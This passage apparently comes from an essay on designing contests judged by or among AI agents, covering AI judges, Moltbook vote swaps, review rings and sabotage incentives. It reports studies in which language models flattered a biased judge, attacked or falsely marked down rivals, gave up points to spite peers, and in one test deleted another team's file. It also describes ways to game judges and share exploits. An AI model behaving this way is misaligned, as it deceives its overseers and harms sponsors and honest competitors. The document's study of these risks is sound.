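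Another AI model rated the answers for flattery, inflammatory language, exaggerated claims about the author's own work, and attacks on rivals. The average of these ratings is the competitive-behavior score below. On the persuasion task, the models wrote short argumentative essays on social questions. On the search task, they searched for the answer to a difficult factual question.

| Four models | Competitive behavior, persuasion | Factual accuracy, persuasion | Correct answers, search |
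|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 0.27 | 0.50 | 24% |
| Competition | 1.18 | 0.26 | 20% |
| Competition with a fair judge | 0.71 | 0.36 | 10% |

The threat of removal made the essays more boastful, more aggressive and less accurate, and the models drifted off topic. On the search task, where answers are right or wrong, competitive behavior rose only from 0.07 to 0.19. A judge should therefore expect more salesmanship from competing agents on open-ended work than on factual tasks.

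The fair judge was an AI model that scored each answer after every round and pointed out its weaknesses. It reduced competitive behavior on every task and made the open-ended answers more accurate, but correct answers on the search task fell by half. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge's comments made the models converge and discouraged the guesses that a hard search needs. The scoring criteria may have contributed, because the judge was told to rate both how likely an answer was to be accurate and how much confidence it showed, which could favor a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one.

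Ma and colleagues also tested a judge instructed to praise one chosen model whatever it wrote. Flattery increased markedly, especially from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4, while attacks and inflammatory language still decreased. The models seem to have detected that the judge's approval no longer depended on the work, and they tried to please the judge instead. A sponsor that publishes its judge's comments during a contest can reveal such a preference to every agent that reads them.

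The threat of removal was only an instruction, and an operator could easily write a similar one.

### Choosing and running a panel

Neither the sponsor nor the contestants should have sole control over appointing judges. An outside body can choose them, or each side can strike names from a list. This adds fees and takes time, and the best-qualified people are often the hardest to use because they usually have friends, rivals or methods of their own in the field. When Harrison first came to London, the astronomer Edmond Halley felt unable to judge his clocks and sent him to George Graham, who was himself a clockmaker.

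For an AI panel, the sponsor can publish the grading criteria at the start, then draw the judges by lot after entries close from a list of models from several companies. Operators then can't tune an entry to one judge. The drawbacks are that they also can't use the judge to improve honest work, and the sponsor has to test every model on the list beforehand. The judge needs access to the entry itself, not only the agent's description of it. METR observed that AI reviewers adopted the viewpoint of the agents they reviewed.

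Hiding contestants' names from the judges takes little work and addresses favoritism, which a fixed prize total does not. Someone has to remove names from files and comments, and a judge may still recognize a contestant's style. An AI judge can favor familiar writing without recognizing who wrote it. Hiding the judges' names from the public is riskier because outsiders can't then detect patterns in a judge's marks, as happened in figure skating. A sponsor worried about threats or bribes can keep the judges' names secret until it has paid the prizes, then publish them with the individual scores.

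Publishing the judges' reasons lets losing contestants find mistakes. It also shows operators what the panel rewards and overlooks, so a sponsor who runs the contest again will need to revise the criteria or change the judges.

A person should reread at least the entries that are about to win money. If 100 agents enter and a careful reading takes an hour at $80, reading everything costs $8,000, while reading the top five costs $400. Any successful manipulation will be among those five, but the reader won't see good entries that the AI panel wrongly marked down. Reading five more at random from the other 95 costs another $400. If the panel has misjudged five of the 95, the sample has only about a 24% chance of including any of them. Rereading entries on which the judges disagree is a better use of the money if the judges' errors are independent, but it misses errors they share, because they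 then agree on the wrong score.

An appeal should go to someone who didn't make the first decision, with access to the entry, the scores and the original measurements. Harrison asked to name someone to check the calculations from an earlier voyage, and the Board refused. He said he couldn't get a copy of the calculations for three years. Giving contestants their own records takes little effort, although a sponsor may have to withhold hidden questions it plans to reuse.

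Free appeals also give losers another chance to win by luck, and an agent can write an appeal in minutes. Suppose nine losers appeal without good grounds, and each has a 10% chance of persuading the reviewer. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%. If the prize is $10,000 and the sponsor refunds the fee after a successful appeal, the fee would have to exceed about $1,100 to make such an appeal unprofitable. That fee would shut out some honest students, so a sponsor might instead limit appeals to specific errors, such as a program that the judge failed to run.

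The sponsor also has to hold the prize until appeals are over. If it pays the original winner immediately and a successful appellant gets a second prize, the total payout is no longer fixed, and the sponsor saves $10,000 by rejecting the appeal.

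## When contestants judge one another

In February 2026, Circle ran a $30,000 hackathon on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, in which the contestants were also the judges. A sponsor who lets contestants judge one another needs no separate panel, and the number of judges grows with the number of entries, but every judge has a stake in who wins.

### The vote on Moltbook

Circle, the company behind the digital currency USDC, awarded prizes in three categories. ClawHub's *Usdc Hackathon*, an instruction file for agents, gives the rules for entrants. To win, an agent had to vote for at least five other projects of its choice, using the same account it had entered with. It was supposed to score each project out of 25 and vote only for those with 15 or more, but Circle didn't enforce this.

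Circle's *Meet the Winners of Our First USDC OpenClaw Hackathon* (2026) reports more than 200 submissions and 1,800 votes. Circle's *Altruist and Adversary* (2026), published a month later, gives exact totals of 204 submissions and 1,851 votes. Both vote counts include 499 votes for invalid entries, so only 1,352 votes, or 73%, went to valid ones. Many agents had left out the required title or invented a category for their project.

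Votes alone didn't decide the winners. Many agents with leading projects never cast the five required votes, though some of them had voted for themselves or several times for the same project, so they were able to vote. Circle acknowledges that some of these projects would have won if their agents had followed all the rules. The prizes went instead to a tool that lets agents pay for AI models, a security scanner for agents' add-ons and a voting system for agents. Neither report gives each project's vote count, so outsiders can't tell where the winners ranked in the voting.

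Some agents offered to vote for any project whose agent voted for theirs, and one such post drew 99 comments. The rules didn't forbid this. They warned agents to ignore any text in a submission that told them how to vote, but that warning does little to prevent a swap that both sides want. Every agent had five votes to give away, so it lost nothing by swapping them. Submissions received about nine votes on average, so five swapped votes could raise a typical project's total by more than half.

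Circle suspected people were behind some of this. When its staff asked chatbots to write a similar offer, some models refused, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, and others warned that the offer might break the rules. The most popular comment on the contest's opening post was the opening of the *Bee Movie* script, an old internet joke that a person had probably pasted in. *Agents in the Wild* (2026), a study of 137,485 Moltbook posts, found that the accounts posting most about cryptocurrency belonged to coordinated clusters, which suggests that a few operators ran many agents.

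A traded vote counts the same whoever arranged the trade, so it is a problem for the sponsor either way. But the contest is weak evidence that agents trade votes on their own initiative.

### Colosseum's votes and panel

Colosseum's $100,000 hackathon, held the same month, also let agents vote but left the decision to a panel. Colosseum's rules for agents state that votes are "for discovery, not ranking". Its guide for the public, *For Humans*, is less clear, telling readers that their votes "help determine the winners" and then that a panel decides.

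The two statements are compatible if votes matter only indirectly. According to Colosseum's FAQ, vote counts help judges identify standout projects. An agent could still gain from extra votes, because judges with many projects to read may start with the popular ones.

Colosseum counted agents' votes and people's votes separately. It threatened to disqualify anyone who paid for votes, organized groups of voters or used bots, and monitored voting for suspicious patterns. Circle had no such ban, and it now advises organizers to forbid collusion explicitly. Some sponsors still leave the decision to agents. Systemind's online event in September 2026 offered a prize for the product that the competing agents ranked highest, with no human vote.

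### Marking down a rival

Suppose two projects have ten votes each, and the agent behind one of them hasn't voted yet. It thinks the other project is better. If it votes honestly, it loses 11 to 10. It can avoid losing by voting for a project that has no chance, or by giving its rival a low mark if the contest uses marks. A ban on voting for oneself doesn't prevent either tactic.

*Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game* (Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing, 2016) found in a laboratory experiment that people mark rivals down. One of the researchers describes the design in *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair*, published in The Conversation. The 144 participants drew pictures on a computer and submitted them to exhibitions of their choice. In each round, every reviewer marked three other people's pictures from 0 to 10 without knowing who had drawn them. Pictures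 with high marks went on display and earned their creators money.

In one version, each displayed picture earned a fixed sum. In the competitive version, the successful artists split the reward, so each earned more when fewer pictures succeeded. Competition made the pictures more varied and innovative over time, but it also made reviews less fair. Some reviewers deliberately marked down pictures competing with their own for the same exhibition, and reviewers agreed with one another less.

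The researchers then had 620 outsiders rate the pictures, and these raters didn't find the competitive pictures more creative on average. By those ratings, reviewers in the competitive version rejected many more good pictures, while reviewers in the other version accepted more poor ones. Competition can therefore widen the range of entries a sponsor receives but make the contestants worse at choosing among them.

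These reviewers were people who kept what they earned. An agent whose operator has told it to win has a similar reason to mark down a strong rival.

### Splitting the field into two groups

A voting rule is impartial if contestants can't change their own chances of winning by changing their votes. Alon, Fischer and colleagues (2009), in *Sum of Us*, analyzed rules of this kind for contestants who care only about whether they win. For a contest with one winner, their main method works as follows:

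1. Assign each entrant at random to one of two groups.
2. Ignore every vote for someone in the voter's own group.
3. Toss a coin to decide which group will supply the winner.
4. From that group, choose the entrant with the most votes from the other group.

An entrant's vote can affect only who comes first in the other group, so nobody gains by voting dishonestly. With two prizes, the sponsor takes one winner from each group and doesn't need the coin. In an example from Alon and colleagues with six entrants and two prizes, the method picks a pair with four votes between them, although the best pair has five.

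The method guarantees that the winner has, on average, at least a quarter as many votes as the most popular entrant. The worst case is a contest in which only one entrant votes. The entrant who receives that vote wins if the coin favors their group and the voter is in the other group, each of which has a chance of about one half.

No impartial rule can guarantee a winner with, on average, more than half as many votes as the most popular entrant. *Optimal Impartial Selection* (2013) also gives this limit. Suppose that A and B vote for each other and nobody else votes. At least one of them, say A, wins no more than half the time. If A withdraws its vote, an impartial rule must leave A's chance of winning unchanged, even though A has now received the only vote. A rule without randomness does even worse, because it must make A or B lose every time and so can deny the prize to the only entrant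 that received a vote.

The loss shrinks as the number of winners grows, but with a single prize, the coin toss makes the best entry lose half the time even if everyone agrees that it's the best. A sponsor can avoid this by asking an outside judge to compare the two group winners. The sponsor could also split a $10,000 prize into two of $5,000, one for each group. But if 50 entrants form two equal groups, the two best entries will be in the same group 49% of the time, and the second-best will then get nothing.

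Splitting the field also keeps some reviewers from judging the entries they understand best. *Strategyproofing Peer Assessment via Partitioning* (Dhull, Jecmen and colleagues, 2022) measures this loss by scoring the reviewer's expertise for each pairing of reviewer and entry. A random split keeps at least half of the best possible total on average, because about half of the ideal pairs end up in different groups and can still be used. A sponsor can do better by choosing the groups carefully, but with four reviewers per entry, no split can guarantee more than five-ninths. The loss may be smaller for agents, since many of them run on the same few models and probably have similar expertise.

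The method doesn't work against voters who cooperate. Two entrants in different groups can agree to vote for each other, and both gain. Alon and colleagues proved that a rule preventing even two entrants from gaining together can hardly do better than a random draw. With 50 entrants and one prize, such a rule can't guarantee that the winner has more than 1/49 as many votes as the most popular entrant. The swaps on Moltbook were deals of this kind, and an operator with two accounts can make the same trade without finding a partner.

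### The chance of drawing an ally

A sponsor can't prevent such deals, but it can make them hard to carry out by assigning reviewers at random. Two allies can then help each other only if they are assigned each other's entries. In *When Reviews Gate Access*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) calculated how often this happens at large machine-learning conferences, where authors review one another's papers and some form rings whose members give one another top marks.

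Suppose a contest has *A* entrants, each entry gets *R* reviewers, and its author has *m* allies. Li and colleagues define an exposure index,

*E* = *R*·*m*/(*A* − 1)

which is the average number of allies among an entry's reviewers. If the sponsor assigns reviewers at random, the chance that an entry gets at least one ally satisfies

1 − exp(−*E*) ≤ chance ≤ *E*

The chance is slightly below *E* because *E* counts an entry with two allied reviewers twice.

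Take 50 entrants, four reviewers per entry and a ring of five, so that each member has four allies. Then *E* is 16/49, or 0.33. The exact chance comes from multiplying the probabilities that each reviewer in turn is not an ally:

1 − (45/49) · (44/48) · (43/47) · (42/46) ≈ 30%

With 500 entrants, *E* falls to 0.03 and the chance to about 3%.

This protection disappears if reviewers can choose what to judge. Many conferences let reviewers bid for the papers they want. Suppose the organizer grants each ally's bid with probability *π* and then fills the remaining places at random. The chance of getting an ally is then at least

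1 − (1 − *π*)^*m*

This formula doesn't include the number of entrants, so adding entrants can't lower the chance below this floor. The table shows the results for four reviewers and four allies.

| Entrants | Random assignment | 10% of allies' bids granted | 30% of allies' bids granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30% | at least 34% | at least 76% |
| 500 | 3% | at least 34% | at least 76% |
| 5,000 | 0.3% | at least 34% | at least 76% |

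Circle let agents vote for whichever projects they liked, which is like granting every bid. To keep the chance below 10%, an organizer could grant at most 2.6% of allies' bids in a ring of five, or 0.55% in a ring of 20. Since the organizer doesn't know who the allies are, it would have to apply the same limit to everyone's bids, and might as well not offer bidding.

A larger field also doesn't help if the ring grows with it. An operator who holds 101 of 500 accounts has 100 allies for each entry. The index is then 0.8, and each entry has a 59% chance of drawing an ally.

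### What a ring gains

In simulations by Li and colleagues, a top mark from an ally changed the decision for about 31% of the papers that received one. They simulated 6,660 conferences, each accepting the top 27% of papers, with simple decision rules in place of people. They matched the simulations to public statistics from the real conferences NeurIPS and ICLR.

When 10,000 reviewers were assigned at random, collusion got 0.24% of a 20-member ring's papers accepted. The share rose to 71% when the organizer granted 30% of the members' bids to review each other's papers, because each paper had 19 allies bidding for it and several often ended up on its panel. These percentages wouldn't carry over to a contest with a single prize, where most entries are too far from first place for one mark to change the result.

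The damage also depended on how many allies each researcher could have. With no limit, simulated researchers in a field of 100 each allied with about half the field, and the total value of accepted papers fell by 35%. With a limit of five allies, it fell by less than 1%. A detection system that flagged about 324 pairs in each run didn't restore the lost value. Sponsors can't limit private agreements directly, but random assignment makes each agreement worth less.

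Rings also have more reason than lone contestants to mark down outsiders. If a low mark drops a rival out of a winning place, the next entry in line takes that place. A lone contestant benefits only if that entry is its own, while a ring of five benefits if any of its five members has that entry, at the same risk of getting caught. In the simulations, rings that could also mark outsiders down always gained more than rings that could only help their members.

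### Rings of language models

Li and colleagues also ran 90 simulated conferences in which language models made the decisions. Each conference had 50 agents and ran for ten rounds. Where the rules allowed collusion, there were two rings of five agents. A reviewer could report the honest score or give a rival a score two levels lower. A reviewer in a ring could also give an ally the top score. Any false score carried a 1% risk of an audit and a two-round ban.

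The table shows how often reviewers marked a rival down when they had the chance, in conferences that let every agent submit the same number of papers.

| Model | Reviewers outside rings | Ring members working for the ring | Ring members told to count only their own papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 12% | 75% | 39% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 13% | 30% | 26% |

With DeepSeek, ring members marked outsiders down more than six times as often as other reviewers did, and with Qwen more than twice as often. This is partly good strategy, because a ring does gain from it. But when the researchers told members to consider only their own papers, 44% of the gap remained for DeepSeek and 71% for Qwen. A program that maximized its own acceptances under the same instruction showed no gap. Telling a model that it belongs to a group therefore seems to make it harsher toward outsiders than the rewards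 justify.

The agents never read any papers, though. Their instructions gave them the honest score and listed the false ones as options, along with the payoffs and penalties. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how ring membership changes a model's choices in a game than of how often agents would cheat when reviewing real work.

Marking rivals down also didn't reduce the total value of the accepted papers in the DeepSeek runs. With equal submission limits and no rings, this value was about 8% higher than under honest reviewing. One possible reason is that agents in these runs submitted papers more often, so the conferences accepted more of them.

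### Setting up the reviews

A sponsor who wants contestants to judge one another should assign the reviews at random and let nobody choose what to judge. The formulas for the chance of drawing an ally have been proved, so they apply to any contest with truly random assignment. Estimates of how often an ally's mark would then change the result come only from simulations.

Dropping the highest and lowest marks for each entry also helps. In Li and colleagues' simulations with 50 reviewers, it removed 31% of a ring's advantage, but the evidence on rings comes only from simulation. The freeski results described earlier show that trimming can work with human judges, though those judges weren't competing for the medals.

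Trimming makes honest results slightly noisier. With four honest reviewers and normally distributed errors, averaging only the middle two marks raises the variance by about 19%. Using fewer reviewers is worse, because in simulations where allies could bid, cutting the number from four to two raised a five-member ring's success rate from 30% to 46%.

Splitting the field into two groups is worth adding because it removes a lone contestant's reason to mark rivals down, but it doesn't protect against rings. In the 50-entrant example, an entry still has 0.33 allies among its reviewers on average. About half its allies are in its own group and can't review it, but each ally in the other group is about twice as likely to.

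The sponsor also has to make sure that the agents finish their reviews. Before the deadline, a program can check for missing reviews and notify the agents who owe them, along with their operators. Circle's winners might have been different if it had done this.

For a large prize, organizers can use the contestants' marks to draw up a shortlist and have outside judges choose the winner. To win, a ring of colluding contestants would then have to get an entry onto the shortlist and also convince judges who aren't part of the ring. However, any entry the ring gets onto the shortlist still takes a place from an honest one.

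## Sabotage of rivals

Contestants who judge one another can hurt a rival with a low mark. Contestants who share computers, storage or a queue for trial runs can damage a rival's work, for instance by deleting its files or tying up the machine it needs. If the contest is a game, they can hurt a rival through their moves. A rank-order tournament rewards all of this, since only the order of the scores counts.

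### Why sabotage calls for a smaller prize spread

Personnel managers often favor fairly equal pay because they think it reduces conflict. In *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, Lazear (1989) agreed in the case of workers whose rewards depend on how they compare with one another. Better workers may dislike a narrow pay gap, but it reduces what workers can gain by harming colleagues.

The two-contestant tournament described earlier can show how this works. Let *s* be the number of points each contestant takes from the other. Contestant 1's score is then

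*e*₁ − *s*₂ + *ε*₁

Suppose that effort again costs *c*·*e*²/2 and sabotage costs *d*·*s*²/2. A point gained and a point taken from the rival are worth the same, so each contestant chooses

*c*·*e* = (*W*₁ − *W*₂) · *g*(0) = *d*·*s*

A larger prize spread therefore increases effort and sabotage in the same proportion, as it did effort and manipulation. Unlike manipulation, this kind of sabotage destroys some of the work, so the sponsor receives only *e* − *s* from each contestant. The table uses the earlier values, with *c* = 5, *d* = 10 and each point of quality worth $150 to the sponsor.

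| Prize spread | Effort | Sabotage | Quality delivered | Value of quality | Cost of effort and sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 10 | 5 | 5 | $750 | $375 |
| $10,000 | 20 | 10 | 10 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| $15,000 | 30 | 15 | 15 | $2,250 | $3,375 |

Without sabotage, the best spread would be $15,000. With it, the sponsor should multiply that figure by (*d* − *c*)/(*d* + *c*), which is one-third here, and offer a spread of $5,000. If sabotage costs no more than effort, contestants destroy all of each other's work and the best spread is zero. That could easily happen with AI agents, since a program can flood a shared queue with requests while spending only a few cents. If sabotage lowers the rival's score without damaging the work, as an unfair mark does, the best spread is $10,000.

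Lazear also recommended keeping contestants apart, especially hostile ones. Tachibanaki and Takeuchi (2004), in *Treatment of Hawks and Doves*, use a model based largely on his. Hawks find sabotage easier than effort, and doves the reverse. Suppose the easier activity is half as hard as the other, and the prize spread leads a hawk to put in 20 points of effort and 40 of sabotage, and a dove 40 of effort and 20 of sabotage. Two competing doves each deliver 20 points after subtracting the other's sabotage. A hawk and a dove competing with each other both deliver nothing, and two hawks destroy more than they produce.

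Separating hawks from doves helps because the sponsor can then offer the doves a large prize spread and pay the hawks a flat fee. Separation by itself doesn't raise the total, because the doves' gain equals the hawks' loss. Hawks have no reason to enter a contest designed for hawks, so the sponsor has to identify them first.

### Harming one rival among many

If ten agents compete and one ruins a rival's entry, the other eight benefit as much as the saboteur. Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, concluded that sabotage is mainly a problem in small contests, because the saboteur makes all the effort but shares the benefit with the remaining rivals.

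With *n* equal contestants, taking a point from one rival raises the saboteur's chance of winning by only 1/(*n* − 1) as much as adding a point to its own score. The table shows how much a point of each kind is worth for a single $10,000 prize, with the same amount of luck as before.

| Contestants | Adding one point to one's own score | Taking one point from one rival | Taking one point from every rival |
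|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| 4 | $91 | $30 | $91 |
| 10 | $55 | $6 | $55 |
| 100 | $9 | $0.09 | $9 |

The last column is an important exception. An agent that floods a shared queue slows every rival at once, so a larger field doesn't make flooding less attractive relative to honest effort. Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009) report in *Sabotage in Tournaments* that in their earlier experiments, the number of contestants had almost no effect on people's behavior. But sabotage in those experiments hit all opponents equally, so the experiments didn't test Konrad's argument.

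A large field also does little to deter sabotage if only two entrants have a realistic chance of winning, because each gains almost as much from harming the other as it would in a two-entrant contest.

### Why the strongest contestant suffers most

Contestants who know one another's abilities will direct their sabotage at whoever is most likely to beat them. Münster (2006), in *Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation*, studied this with at least three contestants and a single prize. If one rival has a better chance of winning than another, a contestant gains by moving some of its sabotage from the weaker rival to the stronger one. When each point of sabotage does the same damage and the effort required depends only on the total amount, contestants keep shifting their sabotage until all their rivals are equally likely to win. If everyone sabotages everyone else, all contestants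 have the same chance of winning, even when their abilities differ a great deal.

Suppose three contestants compete for $10,000. Two are able, and each puts in 20 points of effort at a cost of $1,000. The third finds effort twice as costly and puts in ten points at a cost of $500. If sabotage costs as much as the able contestants' effort, each of the three spends $250 to take a total of ten points from its rivals. In equilibrium, each able contestant loses about 13.3 points and the third loses 3.3, leaving all three with about 6.7. Each therefore wins a third of the time, for an average of $3,333. After costs, an able contestant nets about $2,080 and the weaker one about $2,580.

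An able operator who could earn $2,300 elsewhere would therefore stay out, while a weaker one with the same alternative would enter. Münster shows that in some cases only the least able want to take part. But the result depends on how costs rise, and contestants' chances do not fully equalize when their abilities differ very widely. In one of his examples, with two able contestants and one weaker one, chances are equal as long as the weaker contestant's costs are no more than 2.5 times the others'.

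Sabotage also puts contestants who are easy to harm at a disadvantage. For example, an operator whose agent relies on a public server may lose to one with worse software but better security. Münster adds that knockout rounds don't fully solve the problem, because a semi-finalist can gain by sabotaging the stronger contestant in the other semi-final.

Experiments with people support the main prediction. In three-person contests run by Gürtler and colleagues (2013), contestants who led before the final round suffered more sabotage than the others. People who expected this worked less in the early rounds.

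### Sabotage among people

Saboteurs usually hide what they do, so most of the evidence comes from lab experiments. Harbring and Irlenbusch ran one with 336 students over 30 rounds. In each group, one student set the prizes and three competed for them, choosing how much effort to make and how much to sabotage. Both cost them money. Each point of sabotage took one point from each rival. The table gives the averages from the main version of the experiment.

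| | Equal pay | Tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 24.9 | 37.9 |
| Sabotage | 5.7 | 11.0 |
| Output after sabotage | 13.6 | 16.0 |

The tournament increased effort by 13 points, but sabotage offset most of the gain. Moving from equal pay to the largest spread raised effort by about 21 points and sabotage by about eight, while theory predicted increases of 56 and 16. A higher total payment with the same spread raised effort without changing sabotage.

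In another version, the instructions described an employer and employees and called the destructive option "sabotage". Average sabotage fell from 9.5 to 7.1, but under tournament prizes it fell only from 11.0 to 9.9, which could have been chance. Letting the whole group exchange messages reduced sabotage to 4.4, partly because many groups agreed on high, equal pay. The benefit disappeared in the last round, when nobody had future cooperation to protect.

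Competitors can also sabotage rivals by misreporting their work. In *Tournaments and Office Politics*, Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007) had 160 students address and fill envelopes for half an hour in groups of eight. Each student then counted the others' envelopes and rated a sample for quality, as did a letter carrier with no stake in the result. Students earned $1 per envelope, adjusted for quality, and in some groups the top producer also received $25.

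When only a supervisor's assessment counted, the bonus increased output by about 1.1 envelopes per person. When the students' assessments of each other also counted, output fell by about 2.5 envelopes, to below the level with no bonus. Students credited their rivals with about two fewer quality-adjusted envelopes than the letter carrier did. Only 60% of them expected their own work to be counted accurately, and Carpenter and colleagues attribute the drop in effort to the expectation of inaccurate counts. A contest can therefore lose good work to the fear of sabotage as well as to sabotage itself.

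Some people harm rivals even when rank earns them nothing. In *The Dark Side of Competition for Status* (2014), Charness, Masclet and Villeval paid people a fixed amount for a task. Telling them how they ranked improved their performance. But when they could also pay to impair others' performance, some did, and effort was significantly lower than with rankings alone. The students in Harbring and Irlenbusch's experiment also sabotaged one another when they were paid equally, although they gained nothing by it.

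A rule change in football allowed a test outside the laboratory. The reward for a win rose from two league points to three, which made a win worth more relative to a draw. Garicano and Palacios-Huerta compared Spanish league matches with matches between the same teams in another competition, where the rewards hadn't changed. According to Harbring and Irlenbusch, teams used more forwards and took more shots after the change, but they also used more defenders and received more yellow cards. Carpenter and colleagues report that the net effect on scoring was zero. The comparison is well designed, but it measures sabotage only roughly, because defending is a legitimate part of football and referees don't see every foul.

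### What AI agents do to rivals

There is much less evidence on AI agents. *neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models would give up points to keep another model behind. The researchers told eight models, all now superseded, that they were being evaluated alongside a peer and offered them four options. One set of payoffs was as follows.

| Option | Model's points | Peer's points |
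|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 |
| B | 4 | 2 |
| C | 1 | −1 |
| D | −3 | −5 |

Each model chose once, learned whether it was ahead or behind, and could change its choice. It then learned what the peer had supposedly chosen and could change again. The 56 pairings and 16 situations produced 896 conversations for each set of payoffs.

A model maximizing only its own points would always choose A. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 chose B throughout, which lowered their own score by one point and the peer's by five. They described this as fair or mutually beneficial, but it also put them ahead. In one conversation, a Qwen model switched from A to C, which lowered its own score by four points and the peer's by eight. Ramamoorthy and colleagues call this spite, but it may have been poor reasoning, since B would have given Qwen the same two-point lead and three more points. Llama 4 Maverick was the most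 destructive overall, while Grok 3 mini mostly maximized its own points.

No peer actually played, and nobody lost work or money. The researchers also gave the models questionnaires about envy, but a model's description of its feelings is weak evidence of what it would do. In the point game, some older models sacrificed points when a prompt drew attention to a rival, but that isn't enough to estimate how often a current agent would delete a competitor's files to win $10,000.

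In the simulated conferences of Li and colleagues, language models gave rivals falsely low scores, and in *The Hunger Game Debate*, models threatened with removal attacked their competitors' answers. Neither experiment gave an agent the chance to damage a rival's work. In Gray Swan's tests, an agent did delete another team's file within the test environment, but that team wasn't a rival. An agent can evidently harm others by pursuing its own task carelessly, so a sponsor can't rely on a smaller prize to prevent all such damage.

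### Ranking contestants only against those they don't play

Some contests can't keep entrants apart because they consist of games between entrants. A common example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose in each round whether to cooperate. Each does better in a given round by refusing, but both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld explains how ranking distorts such games.

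Suppose a sponsor runs a contest to find programs that cooperate well. One program has 900 points and its opponent has 950. The first program can make a move that would take five points from itself and 100 from its opponent. If the sponsor pays $1 a point, the program would lose $5 by making the move. If the sponsor pays by rank, the program would be rewarded for harming its opponent, because it would then lead 895 to 850.

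Oesterheld proposes dividing the entered programs at random into two groups, as Alon and colleagues do with voters. Each program plays every program in the other group and none in its own. The sponsor then ranks each group separately. A program never competes for rank with its opponents, so it gains nothing by lowering their scores.

Playing fewer opponents makes the result less accurate. With 40 entrants, each program plays 20 opponents instead of 39, which increases the error from the chance selection of opponents by about 40%. This loss of accuracy matters less in a large contest, but the average entrant there also has less reason to harm a randomly chosen opponent.

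The incentive to harm opponents returns if anyone combines the rankings. If a news site puts all 40 scores in one list and names the highest scorer as the real winner, prestige depends on beating members of the other group, and each program again benefits from lowering its opponents' scores. A sponsor who gives a single prize to the better of the two group winners creates the same problem. To avoid it, the sponsor would have to pay both winners or choose between them by lot. If the sponsor publishes the programs, anyone can run the full tournament and produce a combined ranking.

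The sponsor can make such lists harder to compile by publishing only how far each program finished behind the winner of its group. But if identical programs compete in both groups, people can use their results to compare the winners' scores. Suppose a program that never cooperates finishes 30 points behind the winner in group A, and another copy finishes 50 points behind in group B. If the copies earned about the same score, B's winner had about 20 points more than A's. Publishing only ranks prevents this calculation, but it hides whether second place was close, and it can encourage risky strategies because a near miss earns less recognition.

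The split removes only the incentive to harm opponents through play. Programs in the same group are still rivals, so they need separate computers and storage.

### Other ways to protect contestants

When the task doesn't require agents to interact, as with a contest for the fastest sorting program, each agent can work in its own environment. This prevents direct damage, whatever the agent's motive. Münster adds that contestants who don't work together are less likely to know whom to attack, so separation also helps the best contestant win. But the sponsor has to pay for the extra machines, and agents can't build on one another's work, which is how they found the 594-sphere arrangement in EinsteinArena.

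Hiding identities and standings makes it harder to target the leader. Gürtler and colleagues found that people worked harder in early rounds when the organizer kept intermediate results secret. But a sponsor who hides standings loses the extra submissions that Lemus and Marshall attribute to leaderboards. Anonymity also makes it harder for victims to retaliate. Vandegrift and Yavas (2010), in *An Experimental Test of Sabotage in Tournaments*, found that people who faced the same opponent repeatedly chose sabotage less often, but also performed worse, than people whose opponents kept changing. Even when identities are hidden, an agent may recognize a rival by its style of play.

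Admitting more entrants makes sense only if the sponsor has already blocked attacks that hit everyone at once. A larger field also usually means less effort from each contestant and a greater risk of an exploit.

Paying every contestant who meets a fixed standard, such as a pass mark, removes the financial reason for sabotage. But the sponsor has to know in advance what counts as a good result, can't be sure of the total cost, and loses the protection ranking gives against errors that affect everyone's score. The sponsor should also avoid publishing a ranking, since Charness and colleagues found that people sabotage one another for rank even when it doesn't affect their pay. Contestants who don't lose when others succeed also have less reason to keep an exploit to themselves, so they may work together to manipulate the judging.

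## Collusion among contestants

Contestants sometimes get better results by cooperating than by competing, so a sponsor may well want them to help one another. On EinsteinArena, for example, agents shared partial results and together found a better arrangement of spheres. Cooperation becomes collusion when it harms the sponsor. Contestants can agree to do little work and split the prize, or pool what they know about the judge and deceive it together. The payment rule largely determines how tempting each scheme is.

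### Sabotage or collusion

Suppose a sponsor pays $1,000 to every agent that passes a test, and one of ten agents finds an exploit that lets anyone pass. The agent can tell the other nine and still collect its own $1,000, and the sponsor then pays $10,000 for ten worthless entries.

In a tournament, sharing an exploit with a rival is expensive. Suppose two equal contestants compete, the winner gets $10,000 more than the loser, and one of them finds an exploit that adds 30 points to its score. If it keeps the exploit secret, it wins about 77% of the time. If it tells its rival, each wins half the time, so sharing costs it about $2,740 on average. The rival gains exactly that amount, so no sale price would benefit both.

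A sponsor could therefore keep exploits from spreading by setting a large gap between prizes. But a large gap also rewards sabotage and gives contestants more reason to agree to stop working. The table uses the same luck and cost of effort as the earlier two-contestant examples.

| Prize spread | Cost of sharing a 30-point exploit | Gain from taking ten points from the rival | Saved by each if neither works |
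|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $5,000 | $1,370 | $495 | $250 |
| $10,000 | $2,740 | $990 | $1,000 |
| $20,000 | $5,480 | $1,980 | $4,000 |

A pass mark corresponds to the top row, because two contestants who both pass get the same amount. A small spread or a pass mark is safer if agents share computers but the checker is sound, whereas ranking is safer if agents can't reach one another's work but the checker may have exploitable flaws.

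Companies face a similar trade-off when they pay chief executives based on performance relative to rival firms, because an executive can then gain by hurting a rival. VoxEU's *Relative performance evaluation, sabotage, and collusion* reports that membership of a cartel, an illegal agreement among competitors, predicts that a firm will adopt such pay, but adopting it doesn't predict cartel membership. The likely explanation is that relative pay is safer for cartel members, who have less to fear from sabotage.

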